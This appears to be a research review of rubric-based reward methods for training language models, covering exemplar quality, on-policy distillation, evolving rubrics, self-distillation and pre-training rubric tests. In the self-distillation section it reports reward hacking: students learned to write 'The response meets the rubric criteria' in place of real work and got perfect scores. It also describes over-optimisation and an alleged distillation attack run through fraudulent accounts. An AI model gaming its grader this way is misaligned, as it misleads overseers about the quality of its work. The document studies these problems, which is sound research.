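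*AdaRubric* (2026) compares expert-designed and generated rubrics more directly, for tasks in which a model uses websites and software tools. Five experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks from 1 to 5. Expert-designed rubrics averaged 4.6 for relevance, 4.4 for lack of overlap and 4.5 for completeness, compared with 4.3, 4.2 and 4.1 for generated ones. A generic rubric applied to every task scored only 1.6 for completeness. The expert rubrics were better mainly because they covered unusual situations, such as a website that requires visitors to prove they are human or limits how often a program can send requests.

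## Which exemplars make the best rubrics?

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied the answers that the proposer compares and kept the rest of the training set-up the same. Policies did better when the exemplars came from a stronger model and when the proposer made more comparisons. The evidence that mixing answers from many models helps is weaker.

### The set-up

Zhang and colleagues trained separate policies from Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions, on prompts from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, and on a hand-picked general set. GPT-4.1 was the proposer and GPT-4.1-mini the verifier. The general set excluded creative writing, very simple prompts and those needing expert knowledge, and kept prompts for which one answer can be objectively better. Each set had 5,000 training prompts and 1,000 held-out ones.

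GPT-4.1 then compared each policy's answers to the held-out prompts with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base. It received each pair of answers in random order, with an instruction to ignore their length. A win rate of 50% would mean that the policy matched Qwen3-8B.

The rubrics came from five sources:

- the prompt alone;
- one "good" pair, meaning two answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model;
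- one "great" pair from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro;
- four great pairs, compared in successive rounds;
- four "great and diverse" pairs, picked from 16 answers per prompt by a range of leading models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Training signal | General | LMArena | Medical | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained policy) | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
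| Fine-tuning on exemplars | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 0.2999 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 0.3004 |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 0.2912 |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 0.3163 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 0.3348 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 0.3513 |

The prompt-only rubric, which uses no exemplars, accounts for 72% of the total gain on HealthBench and 46% of the gain in the medical win rate. The next table splits the rest of the win-rate gain, in percentage points, by what changed at each step.

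| Change | General | LMArena | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars → one good pair | +2.2 | +3.1 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Good pair → great pair | +3.3 | +0.3 | +4.1 | +2.6 |
| One great pair → four | +1.9 | +1.6 | +4.9 | +2.8 |
| One source model → many | +1.0 | +0.4 | +3.0 | +1.5 |

With 1,000 prompts per set, sampling error alone gives each of these averages a standard error of about 1.2 points. Stronger exemplars and extra rounds each raised the average by a little over two standard errors, and variety raised it by a little over one. The paper reports one figure per condition, so we don't know how much results vary between training runs. Still, every step from the good pair onwards raised all four measures, which would be unlikely if the exemplars made no difference.

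The gains were largest in medicine and smallest on LMArena, where a great pair was hardly better than a good one. Answers to medical questions often depend on details that a weaker model gets wrong or leaves out, so the proposer can learn more from a strong exemplar. LMArena prompts were also not filtered for having an objectively better answer.

### Against copying the exemplars

Fine-tuning the policy directly on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers beat training with the prompt-only rubric by 4.6 points on the general prompts and 4.1 on the medical ones. The two were level on LMArena. The paper gives two HealthBench scores for the fine-tuned policy, 0.2999 and 0.3094, and which method did better there depends on which score is right. One may be a misprint, since every other medical figure that the paper prints twice, including this policy's win rate, matches.

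The rubric from one great pair is the closest match for fine-tuning, since both use two Gemini 2.5 Pro answers per medical prompt. It beat fine-tuning by 0.7 points in win rate and by either 0.007 or 0.016 on HealthBench, a small gain for the extra work of reinforcement learning. With four great pairs, the lead in win rate grew to 5.6 points. The reward model trained on both kinds of answer pairs also had a higher medical win rate than the one-pair rubric, at 30.7%.

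Win rates may overstate how well fine-tuning works, because it copies the exemplars' polished style. Even so, rubrics made from exemplars did not do much better than fine-tuning until the proposer had made several comparisons.

### Do better exemplars help a rubric rank strong answers?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether distinctions drawn from strong exemplars carry over to other models' answers. For each of 1,000 training prompts, they sampled two answers from Qwen3-8B (the strong pair) and two from the untrained policy (the weak pair). They graded each pair with the rubric five times, took the majority result, and compared it with GPT-4.1's preference, counting ties as errors.

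| Rubric | Strong pairs | Weak pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refinement helped most on strong answers, where accuracy matters most according to Zhang and colleagues' theory. Four great pairs added 8.9 points on strong answers and only 2.7 on weak ones. The exemplars came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the strong answers from a small Qwen model, so at least some of the distinctions found in Gemini's answers also applied to Qwen's.

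Ties count as errors, so a rubric can score below 50% without ranking strong answers worse than a coin toss would. This also makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose the original and refined rubrics are both right on 65% of the pairs they don't tie, so that the refined rubric improves only by tying less often. An accuracy of 40.3% then implies ties on 38% of pairs, and 49.2% implies ties on 24%. Scoring each tie as half right would give 59.3% and 61.4%, which shrinks the gain from 8.9 points to about 2.

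Breaking ties is still useful in training, because rollouts with equal scores give GRPO no training signal. But a meaningless criterion, such as one about the number of words in the first sentence, would also break ties, and would raise this accuracy figure by breaking half of them correctly. The better training results suggest that the added criteria were not meaningless, but the accuracy figures alone can't show this. Publishing the share of ties would help.

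The results for the diverse pool also don't fully fit the theory. The pool produced the best policies, but its rubrics were 1.3 points less accurate at ranking strong answers than those from four pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. That difference is within sampling error, so the two may well be equally accurate. If they are, better ranking of strong answers does not explain the diverse pool's higher win rates.

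### What strong and weak exemplars change in a rubric

Zhang and colleagues counted the changes that one pair of exemplars makes to a medical rubric, and recorded which kind of pair led to each of the 21 types of change. Good and great pairs produced almost the same number of changes overall.

Weaker exemplars more often led to basic repairs. They accounted for 67% of the changes that corrected an error, 58% of those that removed redundancy, 57% of those that added a penalty or prohibition, and 56% of those that broadened a criterion to accept other approaches. Stronger exemplars accounted for 59% of the changes that defined a criterion's scope, 56% of those that split a complex criterion, and 55% of those that tightened standards of evidence.

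Zhang and colleagues describe the changes from great pairs as more sophisticated than those from good pairs, but the difference is slight. The most common types of change are about equally frequent in both, and moving about 7% of the changes to a different type would make the two distributions identical. A great pair still gave a medical win rate 4.1 points higher than a good pair. The advantage therefore probably comes from the content of the new criteria, such as which test or drug they specify, rather than the type of change.

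### How long the improvement lasts

Zhang and colleagues also trained for longer on the medical prompts. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined with a single pair, the win rate peaked early and fell rapidly after about 60 steps. With rubrics refined using four great and diverse pairs, the decline began only after about 160 steps. The rubric reward kept rising similarly in all these runs, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the decline.

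Refinement delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to more accurate scoring of the best answers. Rubric length could also contribute, because refinement tends to add criteria and a policy may need more training steps to satisfy a longer rubric. A run with prompt-only rubrics padded to the same number of criteria would help separate these explanations. The long runs used a different learning-rate warm-up period, so their win rates do not exactly match those in the main results.

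### Quality, number or variety?

Only the comparison between one good pair and one great pair isolates the effect of exemplar quality. No run used four good pairs, so four rounds with a cheap model's answers might do as well as one round with an expensive model's. There was also no run in which GPT-4.1 revised its rubric four times without seeing any answers, which would show how much of the gain comes from revision alone.

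The diverse condition enlarged the pool as well as mixing the sources, and picking the top two answers from a larger pool can yield better answers even if variety has no value. Some of the added models may also have been stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro on particular prompts. The pairs did come from many models, since even the most frequent source in the final round, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied only 13.6% of the answers. A fair test of variety would compare this pool with one of the same size filled by Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

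Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, come closer to separating the effect of quality from that of variety. In their method, a model proposes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. The method then splits any criterion that more than two of the answers meet, and removes redundant or misleading criteria. They varied where the sample answers came from and measured how often GPT-4o, using the rubrics it had written, chose the better answer in 350 pairs from JudgeBench. This benchmark contains hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding.

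| Source of the sample answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o only | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3% |

Adding Gemini's answers to GPT-4o's raised the score by 11 points, while adding GPT-4o's to Gemini's raised it by only 0.9, or about three pairs out of 350. Shen and colleagues attribute the gains to exposure to another model's reasoning style, but Gemini's answers alone did nearly as well as both sets together, which suggests that the strength of the exemplars mattered more than their variety.

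JudgeBench probably exaggerates the effect. Its questions tend to have right answers, which the proposer can get from a stronger model's samples. GPT-4o also wrote both answers in every test pair, so samples from GPT-4o were likely to contain the same mistakes the rubric was supposed to catch.

### One model as proposer and judge

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, so that disagreements between a proposer and a different judge would not obscure the effect of the exemplars. Any bias GPT-4.1 has towards policies trained on its own criteria would leave the comparisons between rubrics fair if it were equal in every condition.

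GPT-4.1 may not favour all the rubric-trained policies equally, though. In each round of refinement, it can add more of its own preferences to the rubric. The policy learns to satisfy them, and GPT-4.1 then rewards it for this as the judge. The comparison with fine-tuning is even more vulnerable to this bias, because the fine-tuned policy was not trained with a rubric.

HealthBench offers a partial check, since physicians wrote its criteria. Its scores rose along with the medical win rates, except with one good pair, where the score fell by 0.009. But the benchmark is not fully independent either. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building clinical language models, notes that HealthBench's original grader is GPT-4.1. The choice of grader can change scores substantially. When the researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B to grade one of OpenAI's open models, the score was 16.3 points higher than OpenAI's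 published one. Such shifts matter less when a single grader scores all the policies, as long as its leniency does not depend on how a policy was trained.

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran a stronger check, using a proposer from another company. It repeated the method on three other policies, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as proposer and GPT-4.1 as judge. The method again beat prompt-only rubrics on average, though by only 0.5 to 1.9 points on the hard portion of HealthBench.

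### A less favourable re-run

Shen and colleagues at Meta also tested whether Zhang and colleagues' method helps a judge choose between two answers. The same model, either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the rubrics and judged with them. Besides JudgeBench, they used Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
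|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| From sample answers, in one step | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 67.6% | 66.4% | 56.9% | 66.3% |

Showing the proposer sample answers raised accuracy by 9 to 24 points. Refining the rubric through repeated comparisons added only 0.4 to 1.7 points. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that rubrics written with a reference answer predicted preferences between medical answers more accurately than rubrics written without one, but two of them, Yunzhong He and Bing Liu, also co-wrote *Chasing the Tail*, so this support is not fully independent. The benefit of showing a strong answer is still better supported than the benefit of later refinement, for which the evidence comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' own training runs.

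In three of the four columns, the judge was also slightly less accurate with the refined rubrics than with no rubric. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments do not include a matching condition where GPT-4.1-mini scores rollouts without criteria.

Shen and colleagues then trained two policies on everyday chat prompts. With Zhang and colleagues' rubrics, the reward rose by roughly 10% to 20% during training, about as much as with simpler rubrics. With Shen and colleagues' own method, it rose by up to 160%. These percentages are a poor measure of answer quality, because each policy's reward came from a different set of rubrics. If a policy already meets 80% of a rubric by weight, its reward cannot rise by more than 25%, however much its answers improve.

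## Can a rubric stand in for a teacher during training?

Zhang and colleagues finish every rubric before training starts, so the rubrics stay the same while the policy changes. The policy may learn to meet criteria it used to fail, after which those criteria no longer help it improve. It may also start making mistakes that no criterion covers. A teacher who read each attempt could respond to the current mistakes. Several research groups have tried to get the same effect by writing or revising rubrics from the policy's latest answers. Others have dropped the grader and used the rubric to turn a model into a teacher.

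### A teacher that scores every token

A developer with full access to a stronger model can use *on-policy distillation*. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how probable each token would have been if the teacher had been writing at that point. The reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.3. Researchers call this version logit-based, after the raw scores (logits) from which a model computes its probabilities. Thinking Machines compares it to a chess coach who grades every move from blunder to brilliant. Such detailed feedback reduces the compute needed for training. The developers of Qwen3 reported 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of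 reinforcement learning.

A teacher can assign a high probability to a wrong token. In an illustration from Thinking Machines, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gives low scores to the words where the reasoning goes wrong, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student have compatible thinking patterns and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student. It also requires the teacher's probabilities, but the developers of leading models increasingly release only text.

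### Writing the rubric from the student's current answers

Rubric-based On-Policy Distillation, the method of Hong and colleagues, needs only the teacher's text. Each problem goes through four steps:

1. The teacher writes four answers and the student, Qwen3-4B, writes eight.
2. The proposer reads all twelve and writes one rubric, with 4 to 12 criteria weighted from 1 to 5.
3. The verifier grades each of the student's answers on each criterion, without seeing the teacher's answers or knowing who wrote the one it is grading.
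4. GRPO updates the student, with the rubric score as the reward.

The teacher model also acts as proposer and verifier. As proposer, it is instructed to look for merits that the teacher's answers consistently show and most of the student's answers lack. If the teacher's answers use different methods, the criterion should accept any valid method. It must not reward the wording, style or exact method of a particular teacher answer.

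All eight student answers to a problem share a rubric, so a difference in score cannot come from one rubric being stricter than another. Training makes only one pass through the problems, so the proposer writes each rubric for a single group of answers and never revises it. Later rubrics fit the later policy because they draw on its answers.

One of the problems is to find a whole number n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. The first three terms factorise into n(n+1)(n+2), which is always even, so the expression is odd. An odd number is never divisible by 2024, so the problem has no solution. Rollout A factorises correctly but doesn't give the general argument about odd and even numbers. Rollout C invents a derivation and guesses 337.

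| Criterion | Weight | Rollout A | Rollout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an explicit final answer | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that the expression is odd and 2024 is even | 5 | No | No |
| Factorises correctly | 4 | Yes | No |
| Argues coherently from step to step | 5 | Yes | No |
| Contains no invented numbers or guesses | 3 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 17/22 | 5/22 |

The rubric scores are 0.77 and 0.23. When a judge gave each answer one overall mark, the marks were 0.70 and 0.55, so the rubric's margin is 3.6 times as wide. Hong and colleagues suggest that tidy formatting can hide a logical failure from a judge that gives a single mark.

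The wider margin matters less than it seems, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If these two answers were the whole group, both ways of scoring would give them advantages of +1 and −1. In a group of eight, a wider margin helps if it keeps small grading errors from changing how the answers rank. This rubric also gives the guess of 337 full credit for stating a final answer, since none of the five criteria directly tests whether the final answer is right.

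### Results in mathematics

Hong and colleagues chose the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher because they needed to read its probabilities to compare the method with logit-based distillation. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.63% |
| Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | 17.29% |
| Logit-based distillation | 32.82% |
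| Logit-based distillation with an extrapolated reward | 35.25% |
| Rubric-based distillation | 45.87% |
| Teacher | 56.46% |

The rubric method closed 74% of the gap between student and teacher, compared with 42% for logit-based distillation. On AIME 2024, rubric training matched the best result of logit-based distillation after 1,600 training samples and 5.5 hours, compared with 15,400 samples and 34.4 hours. The researchers estimate that the whole rubric pipeline cost about $1,500 in model calls.

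Logit-based distillation uses only the teacher's next-token probabilities, while the rubric method also uses its ability to compare and check solutions. Some of the 13-point lead may therefore come from having a strong model grade the mathematics, rather than from the rubric. The comparison with Qwen3-30B-A3B doesn't test this, because it has no condition in which the teacher grades without a rubric.

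A second set of experiments, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, does include one. Training on the teacher's overall mark, with no rubric, raised the student's AIME 2024 accuracy from 24.17% to 62.50%. The rubric method reached 65.02%, and it was also ahead on the other three competition sets, by 2.1 to 2.9 points. The rubrics do seem to add something, though most of the improvement came without them.

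These gains are for a student that answers directly. The untrained Qwen3-4B already scores 70.42% on AIME 2024 in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length first. That is more than the trained student scores without that mode, so training may have largely brought out reasoning that the model could already do. Rubric training added 5 points with thinking mode on. Outside mathematics, the gains were small even in direct mode, at 0.8 points on science questions and 1.6 on HealthBench. They were also small for Gemma 3 4B, a weaker student from another family, whose average on the four competition sets rose from 6.88% to 8.38%.

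### Does the student come to resemble its teacher?

Hong and colleagues tested how well the two rewards identify right answers, using answers to AIME 2024 problems from several stages of training. They measured this by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They also counted how often each reward would have pushed an answer in the wrong direction, for instance by giving a right answer a negative advantage within its group of eight.

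| Who wrote the answers | AUC, rubric | AUC, teacher's likelihood | Wrong direction, rubric | Wrong direction, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 0.86 | 0.66 | 25% | 47% |
| Student in logit-based distillation | 0.88 | 0.52 | 20% | 50% |
| Student in rubric training | 0.90 | 0.35 | 15% | 60% |

The paper's headline comparison, 0.90 against 0.35, comes from the last row, where answers to which the teacher assigned higher likelihood were more often wrong. The comparison exaggerates the problem because it pools answers from five stages of training. Accuracy rose over those stages while the teacher's likelihood fell, so a right answer was more likely to come from a late stage, where likelihoods were low. The wrong-direction figures avoid this by comparing answers only within a group. By that measure, the teacher's likelihood predicted correctness about as well as chance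 on the first two sets of answers and somewhat worse than chance on the third.

The same experiment gives the most direct evidence available on whether rubric training makes a student imitate its teacher. The table shows the teacher's likelihood as a typical probability per token. Token overlap uses the teacher's 24 most probable tokens at each position.

| Stage | Accuracy | Teacher's typical probability | Token overlap |
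|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 66% | 0.9986 |
| Rubric training, step 50 | 44% | 72% | 0.9996 |
| Rubric training, step 250 | 63% | 65% | 0.9994 |
| Logit-based distillation, final step | 45% | 71% | 0.9995 |

Both measures of resemblance rose early in rubric training and then fell while accuracy kept rising. The pattern is clearer in the probabilities, because the overlap stayed very close to 1 throughout and changed only slightly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the student first picks up the teacher's formatting and conventions, and that the reward then favours correctness over resemblance.

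This is consistent with the hope that a policy can learn a teacher's standards without copying its style. But a low probability can reflect unusual reasoning as well as unusual style, and neither measure counts headings, stock phrases or length. Competition mathematics also leaves less room for style than medical advice does.

### Four exemplars, one or none

Hong and colleagues then varied what the proposer sees, with GPT-5.2-chat as teacher, proposer and verifier. All the scores are for AIME 2024.

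| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric from the problem alone | 60.79% |
| Rubric from the problem and teacher answers | 61.39% |
| Rubric from the problem and the student's answers | 62.25% |
| Rubric from the problem, the student's answers and one teacher answer | 47.08% |
| Rubric from the problem, the student's answers and four teacher answers | 65.02% |
| Teacher's overall mark, no rubric | 62.50% |

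Most of these scores are close together. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and with 16 answers to each, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 3 points from chance alone. Some scores, including 65.02%, can't be plain averages of 480 right-or-wrong results, so the paper must have computed them in a way it doesn't describe. The full method's lead over the other rubrics is plausible but not firmly established. None of the rubrics that left out the teacher's or the student's answers did better than the overall mark.

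The score with a single teacher exemplar is far too low for sampling error to explain. Adding one exemplar to the student's answers lowered the score by 15 points, while adding four raised it by nearly 3. The single-exemplar rubric scored 14 points below a rubric written with no exemplar.

The likely reason is that arbitrary choices in the single teacher answer got into the criteria. The proposer looks for merits that the teacher shows consistently and the student lacks. When there is only one teacher answer, everything in it counts as consistent, including the choice of method, whereas four answers show which features vary. In one case, two teacher answers used proof by induction and two used direct computation, and the proposer noted the difference. The instruction to accept other valid methods was evidently not enough without such examples.

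Mistakes in the exemplar could have the same effect. GPT-5.2-chat gets about a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems wrong, and a proposer given only one answer can't compare it with another to catch an error. A run with one teacher answer known to be correct would help separate the effect of errors from that of arbitrary choices. Repeated runs would also help, since a single run can fail for unrelated reasons.

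A single reference answer sometimes helps. Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics led to better policies when the proposer had one reference answer than when it had none. Their proposer did not compare the reference with a policy's answers, so it may have been less likely to treat every difference as a fault. Medical questions may also depend more on facts that a reference answer can supply.

### Borrowing a stronger model's grades

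GPT-5.2-chat's overall marks were enough to produce most of the gain, so a stronger model can be useful as a grader even to a developer who never trains on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and said they included rubric-based grading tasks in which Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

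Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, called 150,000 samples "only scratching the surface" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and predicted a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He also thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had graded answers during a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. One of Zhang and colleagues' training runs takes about 160,000 gradings, while only some of DeepSeek's exchanges were for grading. Grades pass on less of a model's style than its text does, though the experiments with animal-loving judges suggest that grades can pass on some preferences.

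### Updating a rubric without a teacher's answers

A rubric can also be updated as the policy changes, without any stronger model's answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with rubrics written by people and adds criteria during training. In its example, a rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide rewards saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid still gets full marks, and one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets nothing extra.

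At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to a prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy, and the other from either the starting model or the policy at the previous step. The comparisons produce about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed. o3-mini is instructed to base each criterion on a difference between the two answers rather than on its own knowledge.

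The paper justifies this with a bound on the error in the training update. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks, the error is at most the total weight of the missing criteria multiplied by a term for how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion tightens the bound, but the argument doesn't cover new criteria that are wrong.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts for the first three columns of the table and on expert science questions for the last. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

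| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| + criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| + criteria from pairs, with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| + criteria from pairs, with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

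Criteria drawn from pairs of answers improved every score. As in the mathematics experiments, criteria drawn from one answer at a time did worse, and on GPQA they lowered the model's score. But the GPQA differences are small. The test has 198 questions, so the gain from 36.2 to 38.1 is about four more correct answers.

Human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval score by 16.4 points, but correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers eliminated the gain. Criteria from pairs raised the raw score by up to 8.6 points and the adjusted score by 2.4 to 3.5. This experiment provided no exemplar to copy, so the extra length must have come from the rubrics, the grader or the training.

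*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) uses evolving rubrics to train a model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. Before training, the proposer reads search results for each question and writes a permanent set of criteria. During training, it reads all the current answers and the pages that the policy found, then adds more criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or new information that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative criteria penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score.

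To keep the rubric short, the system drops any added criterion that gives every answer the same score, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps those at the top. This suits GRPO, but once the policy stops copying, the criterion against copying no longer separates the answers and can be dropped. The ranking also favours criteria that divide the answers evenly, whether or not they are good criteria.

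The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6 on four research benchmarks, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. Evolving rubrics account for a small part of the gain over the starting model, Qwen3-8B with search tools, which scored 31.9. Fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, mostly written by GPT-5, raised the score to 53.9, and reinforcement learning added the other 11.7 points. In a separate comparison, evolving rubrics added up to 2 points over the permanent criteria alone, though the gap was still widening when the comparison ended.

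The method also works without a stronger grader. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both proposer and verifier in place of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning still added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the original pair. The rubric writer's advantage seems to come partly from reading several answers and their sources side by side, while the policy writes each answer without seeing the others.

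In these methods the rubric writer doesn't learn. Later methods train it alongside the policy. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) alternates between training the rubric writer on the current policy's answers and training the policy on the new rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates both within each training step and sets them against each other, with the rubric writer producing finer criteria as the policy improves. When a group of answers gets the same score, Chen and colleagues first check why. If the answers differ, they use the group to train the rubric writer. If the answers are nearly identical, they leave the group out of the policy's training.

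A rubric writer rewarded for telling answers apart could learn to rely on trivial differences, so it needs an independent indication of which answer is better. Chen and colleagues use a judge that does not change during training, which again raises the question of that judge's own preferences.

### Dropping the grader

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, remove the grader altogether. They start from the observation that a model does much better when it can read the rubric. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 33% of medical criteria by weight without the rubric and 78% with it. The method trains the model to behave without the rubric as it would with it:

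1. The student sees only the prompt and writes one answer.
2. A frozen copy of the same model sees the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer so far, and computes probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the frozen copy.

This is logit-based distillation in which the teacher and student are the same model, so the student cannot pick up a stronger model's wording from the teacher. An exemplar can influence the student only through the rubric. The rubrics came from RubricHub, whose proposers used strong answers.

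Rezaei and colleagues compared this self-distillation method with GRPO on four Qwen models, using GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's verifier. A stronger model graded the final answers. Self-distillation improved medical scores by an average of 6.1 points and science scores by 4.9, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. The researchers treat these results as a tie. GRPO needed about a million calls to the verifier for the medical run and 1.6 million for the science run, while self-distillation needed none.

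For the two Qwen2.5 models, GRPO's best policies wrote answers 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as those from self-distillation. An audit of medical answers from the 7-billion-parameter model suggests that the extra text was often wrong.

| Policy | Claims per answer | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% |

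That is roughly 5, 9 and 17 false claims per answer. A language model checked the claims, so the exact rates are uncertain. The Qwen3 models, which reason before answering, did not show the same difference in length.

The method is limited because the student can learn only what the same model could already do when shown the rubric. It achieved about 20% of the possible improvement in medicine and 11% in science. With a stronger verifier, GRPO matched the method on medical questions and beat it on science, 39.2 to 35.9.

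Showing the frozen copy a finished answer instead of the rubric worked less well. For the two Qwen2.5 models, peak medical scores were 25.3 and 34.0 with a sample answer and 27.4 and 36.8 with the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues explain that a single answer may leave out criteria, commit the student to one structure, or "encode stylistic artifacts". Bablani and colleagues found the same with physicians' rubrics. Their version of self-distillation raised the HealthBench score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.169 to 0.215 with rubrics, but only to 0.172 with reference answers. When the student trained on the teacher's answers instead of its own, the rubric's advantage disappeared and both scores fell to about 0.155.

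It is less clear whether distillation can replace a rubric reward. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model as the teacher and showed it the rubric. When scored by the judge that also supplied the training reward, distillation levelled off below direct reinforcement learning on all three benchmarks. When scored by a different judge, which gave credit only for content it could quote from the answer, distillation came out ahead on one benchmark, RubricHub Science, for both Qwen students. Part of reinforcement learning's apparent lead on that benchmark may have come from being trained on the first judge's scores.

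Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. On HealthBench, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 0.673 with both, compared with 0.582 with distillation alone and 0.583 with reinforcement learning alone. When fine-tuning on the teacher's finished answers replaced distillation as the first step, the student scored 0.607.

The teacher had also written those finished answers with the rubric in view, and students that copied them increasingly learned to add claims that their own answers met it. One physics answer omitted the derivation it was supposed to give but included the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria," and it received a perfect score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on RubricHub Science, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the fine-tuned student's answers and 1.7% of the distilled student's. When Wang and colleagues had the same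 judge regrade the flagged answers and ignore these claims, the fine-tuned student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the distilled student's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

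## How can a rubric be tested before training?

Training a policy on a rubric shows how good the rubric is, but only after the developer has paid for the run. Several methods from 2026 are meant to find faults before training. Most involve writing answers that meet or break the criteria and then judging those answers, because people and models both struggle to spot a bad rubric by reading it.

A bad rubric can mislead even careful graders. In *RubricBench* (2026), people picked the better of two answers 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61.0% with Gemini-generated ones.

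### Why reading a rubric is a poor test

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro make a flawed copy of each sound rubric by adding one plausible but harmful criterion. Two smaller models then picked the better rubric in each pair, either by reading the rubrics or by comparing answers written to fit them. Each benchmark supplied 200 pairs, and a tie counted as half right, so guessing would score 0.5.

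| Model and evidence | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rubric texts | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answers | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rubric texts | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answers | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The models did worse than guessing in five of the six cases when they judged from the texts. The spoiled rubric always had an extra criterion, so the models may have mistaken the longer list for the more thorough one. When they judged from answers, they did better than guessing in all six cases.

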